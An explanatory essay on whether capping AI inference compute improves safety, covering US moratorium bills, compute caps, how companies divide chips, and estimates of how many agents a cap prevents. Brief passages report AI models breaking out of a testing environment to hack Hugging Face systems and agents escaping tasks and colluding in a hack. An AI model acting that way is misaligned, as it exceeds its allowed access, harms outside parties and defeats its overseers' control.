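# Whether limiting inference capacity is itself a safety benefit

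## What inference capacity is and how it could be limited

Inference is the running of a trained AI model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. It is distinct from training, the months of computation that produced the chatbot. Inference capacity is the computing power available for running models, which can be measured in chips or in arithmetic operations per second. Governments could limit it directly or as a side effect of stopping the construction of data centers that house AI chips. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a construction freeze in the US Congress in March 2026, citing warnings about AI catastrophe among his reasons.

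A construction freeze also slows training, and the usual safety argument for it is that more dangerous models would arrive later if there were fewer chips to train them. Whether limiting inference makes anyone safer is a narrower question. Some people think it does, because fewer chips can run fewer AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor). Others think it mainly makes useful services scarce and expensive while the leading companies carry on much as before.

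### Training, inference and the chips they share

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that combines them with a text to predict what comes next. It predicts text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. During training, a program measures how wrong each prediction was and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference uses the same prediction procedure but does not change the parameters.

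The amount of computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

As a rule of thumb, generating one token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter that the model uses, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. So training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each token the model later generates takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as generating 60 trillion tokens, three times the length of the training text. A company trains the model once, but the compute needed for inference grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each request.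 Because the same model can give better answers when it computes for longer, which is called test-time scaling, inference capacity affects how good the answers are as well as how many people get them.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do either, though their hardware needs differ. Training needs fast links between thousands of chips and extra memory to compute adjustments to the model, while a chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Some manufacturers sell chips meant for inference only, and companies can move older chips to inference when newer ones arrive. But a data center full of general-purpose AI chips can serve customers one week and train a model the next, and an inspector who looks only at the building and its power supply can't tell which it is doing.

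### Inference that no customer sees

A large amount of inference happens inside AI companies rather than in deployment, the release of a model to the public. Research agents write code and run experiments for the company's staff, and models generate text and worked solutions on which later models train. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, a model attempts the same problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters toward whatever worked. The attempts are inference, and only the adjustment is training in the strict sense. When each attempt is a long task with many steps, the attempts can take more computation than the adjustment.

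The difference between limiting public release and limiting inference capacity matters for safety. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A law about public release would not have applied, because the models were running in a test and serving no customers. The test's computation would have counted toward a limit on inference capacity, although a company under such a limit could still have chosen to run the test.

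External inference is inference that a company serves to customers, and internal inference is inference it uses itself. Internal inference is part of R&D compute, which is all the computing power a company uses to develop models. This covers experiments, data generation, research agents and the final training runs for the models it releases.

Outsiders mostly have to infer from spending how computing power is divided between these uses. The research institute Epoch AI (2025), in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with about $5 billion going to R&D and $2 billion to inference for users. The final training runs of released models made up a minority of the R&D spending. The estimate covers one company in one year, before agents came into wide use, and doesn't give a separate figure for internal inference.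 The total relies on press reports about OpenAI's finances, and dollars track FLOP only loosely because chip prices and cloud discounts vary.

Older measurements from two companies instead show inference taking the larger share. David Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, found that inference took about three fifths of the energy Google spent on machine learning in sample weeks from 2019 to 2021. Carole-Jean Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable AI*, reported that Facebook devoted 70 percent of its AI power capacity to inference, 20 percent to training and 10 percent to experiments. Both companies were then running mostly search, ranking and recommendation systems, so neither figure transfers well to a company that sells a chatbot. Assessments of a cap should probably use a range for the external share, such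 as 30 to 70 percent, and distrust any conclusion that holds only at one end.

### Freezing the total

A capacity cap limits the total computing power installed, whatever its owners use it for. The most developed example in US lawmaking is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026. From the day of enactment, it would ban new and ongoing construction or "upgrading" of AI data centers. Existing sites could keep running, with no restrictions in the bill on what they run.

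The definition of an AI data center is broad, and a site needs to meet only one of two tests. The first is that its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the definition doesn't quantify. The freeze therefore covers both training and inference. The second test applies whatever the site's purpose, and is met if the site has more than 20 megawatts of power capacity and either liquid-cooled hardware or racks that can draw 20 kilowatts or more. AI sites below 20 megawatts can therefore still fall under the freeze through the first test, and a large liquid-cooled computer used only for weather forecasting could fall under it through the second.

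The freeze covers upgrades, but Sanders's text doesn't define the word, so it's unclear whether a company could replace old chips with newer ones in the same racks. The definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, which favors reading the swap as an upgrade, but a company's lawyers would call it maintenance. If swaps are legal, FLOP/s can grow inside existing buildings despite the freeze. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rates its B200 chip at a little over twice the speed of the older H100 for somewhat under one and a half times the power, so replacing H100s with B200s yields roughly 50% more computation from the same electricity supply.

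The moratorium would have no set end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that provide for federal review of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, share the industry's wealth, and set conditions for new data centers on electricity bills, climate, local consent, subsidies and union labor. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Because all of these requirements must be met, the moratorium could last much longer than its supporters expect.

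The Secretary of Commerce would also have to prohibit exports of semiconductors, computers, networking equipment and data storage systems for use in AI data centers, or in training or deploying models at scale elsewhere, to any country without laws comparable to those on that list. The ban would cover re-exports and transfers within such a country. To qualify for exports, a country would need product reviews, worker protections and the other laws on the list; a freeze on construction alone would not be enough. The United States itself would still lack those laws when the ban began, and few other countries, if any, would qualify at first. The ban would close the most obvious way around a national freeze, building abroad with American hardware, but it could not cover chips that Chinese firms design and make in China.

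The U.S. Senate bill requires the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, energy, emissions, noise, finances and jobs. The reports do not have to include computing power or how it is divided between training and inference, both of which matter for judging whether the freeze works.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and nine colleagues introduced the companion bill, H.R. 9442, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the U.S. House on June 24, three months after the Senate version. In August, the legislative trackers PolicySoup (2026) and LegiScan (2026) still showed the Senate bill in the Commerce Committee and the House bill in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

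Two other proposals often come up in the same discussions. The Limits to AI Act comes from CASSE, an organization that argues for an economy without perpetual growth, and Kirsten Stade makes the case for it in Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026). She opens with AI agents that escaped their assigned tasks and with fears of losing control, then turns to energy, water and pollution. She measures data centers by electrical power, giving 0.1 gigawatts for the largest in 2010 and as much as 2 gigawatts for sites operating today. Gigawatts are a reasonable measure of the burden on a power grid, but the inference capacity they represent changes over time because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt. A limit on power would have to tighten every year to hold FLOP/s constant.

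The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, defines its target by what a system can do. The one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, published in Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrows the first category to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Neither document mentions a limit on computing power. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules, and it would also ban what Casar called "AI building AI", according to Scripps News. That ban would restrict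 some internal inference because of its purpose, regardless of the amount. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, the Associated Press reported in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Limiting one system, the shares or the price

A rate cap limits how fast any single AI system may compute while it runs. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes one in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He suggests starting with a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate and a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any model's output. A system running at the full permitted rate would reach the total cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, even if its training had used none of that total.

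The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s equals about 100,000 H100s, since each performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its rated peak with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are common in inference, the same chip is twice as fast and the cap falls to 50,000. The newer B200 reaches about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit work, so the cap equals about 44,000 of them. If a regulator counts the operations that chips actually perform, at perhaps 30 percent of peak, the cap rises to about 330,000 H100s. The number of chips allowed therefore varies by a factor of six or more, depending on the chip, the number format and whether the regulator counts peak or actual operations. Aguirre would have a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, decide how to count, and would require companies to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s).

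The rate cap limits each system but not the number of systems. An owner of a million H100s could run ten systems at the limit, or a very large number of small ones, without breaking the rule. The cap's effect therefore depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre means connected neural networks together with their other software, which suggests that a thousand copies of a model would count as one system only if they exchanged messages. The cap would be hard to apply to the swarm of agents that Resilience describes, which communicated and colluded in a hack, because a regulator would have had to notice that the agents were connected before adding up their computation.

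Some of the enforcement could be built into the hardware. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, which keeps clusters small, and chips that stop after a licensed amount of training or inference until someone renews the license. Aguirre acknowledges that limits on computation are a "somewhat blunt tool". He thinks that unless the limits are quite low, they are unlikely to prevent systems powerful enough to disrupt a society. He intends the caps to block runaway superintelligence, and they would not restrict most commercial inference.

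An allocation rule requires a company to devote a stated share of its computing power to a stated use, such as serving customers or safety research. Because the rule fixes a ratio, a company that doubles its chips doubles the computing power on both sides of the ratio. A rule that sets a minimum for external inference protects inference and reduces the share left for R&D. To enforce an allocation rule, a regulator has to tell a customer's agent from a research agent when both run the same model on the same chips, and measuring power use doesn't distinguish them.

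A tax on use raises the price of computation and lets the quantity adjust. The first uses to disappear are those worth least to whoever pays for them. These may be a student's tenth redraft or a spam campaign, because the tax applies equally to harmless and harmful uses. If the government levies the tax per FLOP, its effect also weakens over time even at a constant rate, because the same work needs fewer FLOP each year and so is taxed less.

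### The dispute, and an example to test it on

People who see a safety benefit in limiting inference argue that fewer chips would mean fewer AI agents running at any moment, because every agent occupies chips while it works. Fewer agents could then go wrong at once or serve a criminal. A cap should also slow automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors, because this research needs chips for the agents and more chips for their experiments. Offices and schools would come to rely on AI more gradually and have time to notice what they had given up. The limit also works without any test of how dangerous a model is, which helps when such tests are unreliable. Keep the Future Human adds the practical argument that auditors can count AI chips, which are scarce, expensive and hard to make, whereas software can be copied across borders for free.

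Their opponents think that a cap on total capacity would restrict the wrong computation. A company that runs short of chips can ration its customers before its researchers, and the work that produces the most capable systems may need only a modest part of the stock. Hospitals and small firms would then have less access, while work on the most capable systems would hardly slow. Algorithmic efficiency also improves each year, so the same chips can do more work. When the freeze ends, an overhang (progress that builds up unused and then takes effect quickly) could undo much of the delay at a worse moment. Even politicians who want strict AI laws don't obviously aim to limit ordinary use. Presenting the September bill, Casar said, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", as Scripps News reported.

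Suppose that a country's AI companies together have 100 units of computing power, measured in FLOP/s, and that this stock grows 2.5-fold a year without restrictions. External inference uses 60 units and R&D uses 40, including 4 for final training runs. The government then freezes the stock completely for two years, and the freeze also bars chip swaps. All of these figures are illustrative, and the two-year term in particular has no basis in S. 4214.

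| Units of computing power | At the start | After two years, no freeze | After two years, frozen, same division |
|---|---|---|---|
| External inference | 60 | 375 | 60 |
| R&D compute | 40 | 250 | 40 |
| of which final training runs | 4 | 25 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 625 | 100 |

After two years, the country has 16 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The last column assumes that companies keep dividing their chips as before, though they are not obliged to.

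The other assumption is that the computation needed for a given piece of work falls by a factor of three each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. The uncertainty range was wide, from five to fourteen months, and the estimate was for training, so applying it to inference is a guess. If the threefold rate is right, the frozen 100 units do as much work after two years as 900 units do at the start, so total output still rises ninefold under the freeze, against about 56-fold without it. The example also assumes that efficiency grows at the same rate in both cases, although a freeze might slow it because some of that growth comes from experiments that need chips.

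The 60 to 40 split is the least certain input. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending would put external inference nearer 30 units and R&D nearer 70. With that split, a company would have fewer chips to take from customers if it wanted to protect its research.

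## Who loses computing power when the total is capped

A freeze limits each AI company to the chips it already has, and the company decides whether its customers or its researchers get less computing power than they need. In the example, customers start with 60 units and R&D with 40.

### How a company divides scarce chips

A company gains by moving a chip from sales to research if the chip is worth more there than it earned from customers. As it moves more chips, it gives up better-paying customers and starts on less promising experiments, so it stops when the next chip would be worth as much in either use. Sales bring in money now, but the company has to guess how much the better models from research will be worth later, so two companies with the same chips and customers could reasonably choose different splits.

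In a simple model, a cap on a company's total computing power does not change the share it gives to research. Let x be the units used for research and y the units serving customers, where x + y equals the total, C. Suppose each doubling of research units adds the same value, so the last unit is worth a/x, where a is the weight the company gives to future models. Suppose also that customers together spend a fixed sum b, so each unit serving them earns b/y. The company stops moving chips between the two uses when a/x = b/y, which gives research a share of a/(a + b), whatever C is.

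On these assumptions, a cap cuts computing power for research and sales by the same proportion, and research's share grows only if the cap raises a relative to b. For research to go from 40 units to 60, a/b has to rise from 2/3 to 3/2, so the company would have to value research 2.25 times as highly, relative to sales, as it did before. If the price of inference instead stays the same however little is on sale, the company wants a fixed number of research chips, and any shortfall comes out of its customers' share. This case is less likely, because a national freeze would probably push prices up.

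Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a similar balance to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In his stylized example, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing power and spends half of it on training. Raising that share to 70 percent would pay for only 1.4 times as much training, so he thought the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or hiring engineers. He also said that companies buy chips in advance and that customer demand then determines how much computing power is left for research, so research gets less when demand exceeds the forecast.

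Amodei wouldn't give Anthropic's own figures. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so R&D made up about 60 percent of the two combined.

### Protecting research and paying for it

Critics of a cap expect companies to protect computing power for research and cut what customers get. A company that stops improving its models loses its customers anyway, and Patel suggested to Amodei that its profits would last about two months. A freeze might increase this pressure, because no company could pull ahead by building more data centers and better methods would be the main way left to win. One of Amodei's reasons for serving customers was that a company without revenue couldn't raise money and buy more chips the next year. That reason is weaker under a freeze, when there are no new chips to buy.

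Revenue would still matter a good deal under a cap, because AI companies rent many of their chips. OpenAI owned hardly any in 2024, according to Epoch AI. When a lease runs out, the chips can go to whoever pays most, so a company with more revenue can get a larger share even if the total is fixed.

Serving customers also seems to have become more lucrative. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025 and took in about $6 billion, or $1.50 for each dollar spent. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt of capacity that cost $10 million to $15 million. That is roughly $3 to $5 for each dollar, though it's for a different company and is a high point rather than an average. While chips are on the market, a company that wants another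 megawatt for research only has to pay the rent. Under a freeze it might have to turn away customers who would have paid $50 million, so research would become more expensive too.

Some of the loss would fall on smaller firms. The leading developers use a minority of the world's AI computing power, but their share has been growing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Companies that earn several dollars for each dollar they spend renting computing power can outbid those that don't, and a freeze on the total wouldn't stop them. If the leaders held 50 of 100 units and took 20 more from everyone else, their computing power would grow by 40 percent without any cut to what their own customers or researchers use.

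### What companies did when chips were short

The shortages of 2025 and 2026 give some evidence that companies sometimes cut research to serve customers and sometimes do the reverse. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that was far more popular than it had planned for. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to keep the product running, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. So a leading developer will sometimes cut research even to serve customers making novelty pictures. Brockman didn't say how many chips were moved or for how long, and he had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice because he was arguing for more data centers at the time.

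Microsoft described a different order of priority on its earnings call of January 28, 2026. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that scarce chips went first to the company's own AI products, such as its Copilot assistants, and then to R&D, with the remainder going to customers of Azure, its cloud service. She said Azure's growth would have been over 40 percent if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. She forecast growth of 37 to 38 percent for the next quarter. In October 2025, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that Microsoft had to fund its own research and that he felt better each time it turned some business away, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

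Microsoft's case supports the critics only in part. Microsoft put research ahead of cloud customers but behind Copilot users, who are also customers. Hood's figure also combines chips for products with chips for research, so it doesn't show how much research gained. And some Azure customers are AI developers, the largest being OpenAI, so some of the computing power Microsoft sells may go to another company's research.

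In March 2026, OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video generator. Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading companies were short of it for both research and commercial work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI told Engadget, in *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), that the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows". Customers lost the product, but OpenAI also told Engadget that Sora's research team would keep working on simulations for robotics.

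But Sora's downloads had fallen 45 percent by January, so OpenAI might have dropped it even if it had spare chips. The freed chips may also have gone to other customers. The week before OpenAI dropped Sora, its head of applications told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

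Anthropic first tried to move demand to quieter hours. Its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled usage limits outside weekday peak hours from March 13 to 28. On March 26, the company made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster at peak times but left weekly limits unchanged. It expected the change to affect about 7 percent of users, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI reset the usage limits on its coding tool, Codex, for all plans (PiunikaWeb, 2026), which gave customers annoyed with Anthropic an alternative.

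In May Anthropic rented more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, whose owner Elon Musk also runs a competing AI developer. It then doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code, its coding agent, and stopped lowering them at peak hours, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Customers had evidently borne part of the shortage and benefited when it eased. Anthropic didn't disclose how much computing power its researchers had in those months, so we can't tell whether it had protected their share. Because the deal used an existing data center, a freeze on construction would not have prevented it.

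Google ran short of computing power for both its services and its research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected a year of tight supply for consumer services, cloud customers and the DeepMind research division, according to CRN's *Google CEO On Being 'Supply Constrained,' Gemini 3 Wins, AI Sales*. The Decoder reported him saying that the shortage had held back revenue in early 2026. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal story, described quarrels among Google's researchers. The company cut the share of chips going to a team under Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known scientists, in favor of another project. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, complained that long-term research got too little computing power. The Journal story relies on unnamed people, but it suggests that a shortage doesn't affect all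 R&D equally, and that a cap might hit speculative work harder than work on the next release.

Companies can also ration by giving less for the same price. An executive at the Indian payments firm Juspay said that the allowances in AI subscriptions had fallen to a fifth of their peak, according to Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026). He attributed this to providers trying to make the plans profitable, so it isn't clear evidence of a shortage. Some startups, however, had committed to more servers than they needed, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

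In all these cases the industry's total computing power was growing fast. A company could favor one use by giving it most of the new chips, and it could promise the others more chips within months. Under a freeze, it would have to take working chips away from someone, with no prospect of replacing them soon. None of these cases involved that kind of choice.

### Moving chips in the example

Without a freeze, R&D compute would reach 250 units after two years. The table shows the result for several ways of dividing the frozen 100 units.

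| After two years | External inference | R&D compute | R&D compared with the start | R&D compared with no freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, same division | 60 | 40 | no change | 84% lower |
| Frozen, 20 units moved to research | 40 | 60 | 50% higher | 76% lower |
| Frozen, 20 units moved to customers | 80 | 20 | 50% lower | 92% lower |
| Frozen, everything in research | 0 | 100 | 150% higher | 60% lower |

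If companies take 20 units of computing power from customers, researchers have more than they started with but far less than they would have had without the cap. Even if the companies stopped serving customers, R&D would have 60 percent less computing power than it would without the cap. So the critics are right that customers could bear the visible cuts, but that doesn't mean research is unaffected.

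How much computing power R&D loses under a cap depends on how fast the stock would otherwise have grown. Suppose the total is capped at 100 units for two years, and R&D starts with 40 units before 20 more are moved to it from customers. At the threefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for the world in 2025, R&D would have reached 360 units without the cap, so 60 is 83 percent less. If growth had been about to slow to 1.5-fold a year, R&D would have reached only 90 units, and 60 is a third less. If R&D instead starts with 70 units and customers with 30, moving 20 units gives R&D 90, which is 79 percent less than the 437.5 it would have had at 2.5-fold annual growth.

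The loss is proportionally smaller over the whole period than at the end of the second year. If the companies moved 20 units to R&D on the first day of a freeze, R&D would have 60 units immediately. Without the freeze, it would start with 40 units and, growing 2.5-fold a year, take about five months to reach 60, so the immediate shift could speed up research at first. Over the full two years, researchers would have 120 unit-years of computing power instead of about 229, a cut of 48 percent.

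Companies could also put all 20 extra units from customers into final training runs, which would then have 24 units, almost the 25 they would have had without a freeze. Experiments and research agents would then be short of computing power, with 36 units instead of 225.

### Capacity that moves abroad

When one place resists a data center, the developer may build it in another. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for a national freeze by citing a project that moved across the state line after it met opposition in Memphis. A national freeze could likewise push construction to other countries.

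The large companies already have building programs they could expand. Microsoft added 31 data centers on five continents in one quarter of 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), although the count doesn't separate American sites from foreign ones. Anthropic plans more inference in Asia and Europe through its deal with Amazon, partly because banks, healthcare providers and governments want their data processed nearby.

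Inference for customers is the easiest work to move abroad, since a request can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second and no request needs thousands of linked chips. This gives companies another way to shift chips toward research. If they rented 20 units abroad, they could shift 20 domestic units to R&D and still serve customers with 60.

How fast this could happen depends on buildings and electricity as well as chips. Rediff found that Indian companies were waiting three to four months for AI chips, and that the main manufacturers of memory had already committed their 2026 output. An American freeze without an export ban would free chips meant for American sites, so that wait would probably get shorter. New sites take longer, and Hood described two of Microsoft's large American projects as taking several years. In a two-year freeze, companies could fill and extend foreign sites already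 under construction, but a site started from scratch might not open until the freeze was ending.

In the example, the freeze prevents 525 units of growth. If American companies installed a quarter of that abroad, they would have about 231 units in total, and the cut would be 63 percent instead of 84. The export ban in S. 4214 would block most of this, but a freeze without such a ban would not. American developers would keep their lead if they rented the chips abroad, though more of their models would run under foreign law, and the lead would shrink if foreign developers bought the chips.

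### How long the American lead would last

The foreign developers who matter most here are Chinese. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group puts the present American lead at four to eight months. It expects catching up to take longer than that because much of China's progress comes from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and from methods that Americans discovered, and both sources would run out if American progress stopped.

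Epoch AI's estimate for the Chinese developer MiniMax fits this reasoning. It put final training runs at only about 12 percent of the company's R&D compute in 2025, excluding its video models. Most of the rest presumably went on finding out what works. A follower can skip some of that work by copying a leader, but would have to do more of it itself if the leader stopped.

The one-year estimate is still a judgment, and the post has no calculation that leads from 4–8 months to 12. The estimate also assumes a halt in development, whereas a freeze on construction would let American research continue, with 40 to 60 units in the example. China would then have to catch up with research that was still advancing, which suggests more than a year. But Chinese developers could keep distilling new American models, so they could probably stay close behind.

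Foreign rivals would need their own computing power to overtake the United States. If the American stock were frozen at 100 units and a rival's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a rival that started with 16 units would catch up in two years, and one that started with 10 would take about two and a half. The growth of China's computing power depends on how many chips it can make or import, so a freeze that let surplus American chips reach Chinese developers would shorten these times.

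The AI Futures Project has several replies to the worry about China. China might also slow down out of concern for its own safety. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so racing ahead may give China better models to steal, and slowing down while improving security might even lengthen the American lead. The group also argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent.

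That last reply works better for the group's own proposals than for a construction freeze. Under those proposals, companies would keep their chips and use most or all of them to serve customers, so a government that changed its mind could let the companies use those chips for research again within days. If it ended a construction freeze after two years, the missing data centers would still take years to build.

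## Estimating how many AI agents a cap prevents

Four quantities determine how many AI agents can run at once:

N = (C × u) / (f × r)

N is the number of agents and C is the inference capacity in FLOP/s. The effective share, u, is the fraction of C that goes into useful arithmetic. Each token takes f FLOP, and each agent produces r tokens per second.

### From a chip count to a number of agents

OpenAI is the easiest company to estimate this for, because it has published its electrical capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this capacity into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI used about half of that for R&D and the other half, equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, to serve users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts each H100 as 1.979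 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so C is about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The leading American companies don't publish the size of their models. Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, or 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and that chips serving users achieved 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable, and its spot checks found that GPT-5.5 produced 30 to 35 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced 40 to 45. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, chips achieve 10 percent of their peak speed and each agent produces 35 tokens per second, then each agent needs 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s and OpenAI's chips for users could run about 25 million agents at once.

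| Assumptions | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 10% effective share, 35 tokens per second | 25 million |
| Same, but 32 billion parameters | 77 million |
| Same, but 300 billion parameters | 8 million |
| Same, but 350 tokens per second | 2.5 million |
| Same, but 2% effective share | 5 million |
| Same, but 0.2% effective share | 500,000 |
| 300 billion parameters and 2% effective share | 1.6 million |

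The effective share affects the estimate most, because an agent reads far more than it writes. Chips have to process the files, web pages and earlier messages an agent is using before they can generate any output. Epoch AI modeled this for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model that uses 32 billion parameters per token. With 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write per request, the modeled rack would generate about 400,000 tokens per second, enough for about 11,000 agents. The arithmetic for the written tokens would use only about 7 percent of the rack's peak 8-bit throughput.

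Longer inputs reduce this further. Epoch AI estimated that all the world's GB200 and similar GB300 chips could together write 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs, which are typical for coding agents, and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. The two longer input lengths would bring the effective share down to about 2 percent and 0.2 percent. But Epoch AI modeled every request as new, while companies can store their processing of earlier text and reuse it at the agent's next step, so actual output is probably higher.

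When agents think longer on each task, the number of tasks they finish falls more than the number of agents that can run. At 35 tokens per second, a task that takes a million tokens lasts about eight hours, so 25 million agents could finish about 75 million such tasks a day. If each task took 10 million tokens, they would finish 7.5 million a day. If users still wanted answers in eight hours, each agent would need to run at 350 tokens per second, and the same chips could run only 2.5 million agents.

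The same method can estimate the effect of blocking a single data center. A data center with 100 megawatts for its computing equipment could hold about 48,000 GB200s, equivalent to 121,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, a freeze that blocked it would prevent about 3.4 million agents.

Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's inference capacity could match, rather than how many agents it could run. It assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference in 2025 and produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, and on that basis the output equaled that of 2.4 to 24 million workers.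 Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. These estimates apply only to tasks that the model can do.

Estimates this uncertain are of little use for predicting the number of agents, but a cap's proportional effect is easier to estimate because most of the uncertainty cancels. If a cap leaves the model, its speed and the effective share unchanged, the number of agents falls in proportion to C. In the running example, customers could run 84 percent fewer agents after two years than without the freeze, whether the starting number was 500,000 or 77 million.

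This proportion could fail to hold for two reasons. First, a cap prevents an agent only if someone would have paid to run it. That condition probably holds, since Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold. Second, how fast a chip writes tokens depends heavily on how fast it can read its memory, so if a law capped only FLOP/s, a company could install chips with faster memory and run more agents without exceeding the limit.

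### Why fewer agents might be safer

A shortage of chips reduces the number of agents that can go wrong or serve a criminal. It could also make each agent slower, which would give people watching an agent more time to stop it. Once a rack is busy enough, adding users slows each user's agents without increasing the rack's total output, so a company might keep all its customers by giving them slower agents.

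Scarcity also raises prices, and users who pay more per token will probably use fewer reasoning tokens on each problem. Agents would then fail more often at long tasks, including harmful ones. Finally, a new model would spread more slowly, so people could discover its faults while fewer users relied on it.

A company can avoid some of these effects by trading copies for speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If halving the speed doubles the number of copies, the same chips could run 50 million copies at human speed. A company under a cap could instead run fewer agents at the same speed, which would give its overseers no more time to react than before.

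Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, makes a stronger case for the importance of scarce inference in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). A company that has just trained a model can use the training chips to run a very large number of copies, so a dangerous new ability could spread through the economy almost at once. Ord points out that the company can run far fewer copies if the ability comes from longer computation on each task rather than from a bigger training run. If a system needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many copies, which would reduce OpenAI's 25 million agents to 250,000.

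The cost per task would rise too, by up to 100 times. Ord thinks the first systems to match people at a job might therefore cost more to run than those people's wages. Few businesses would use them at that price, but safety researchers could study them and governments could see them demonstrated before they had much effect on society. Heavy use of inference limits the number of copies even without a cap. A cap would add to the effect by preventing companies from buying more chips.

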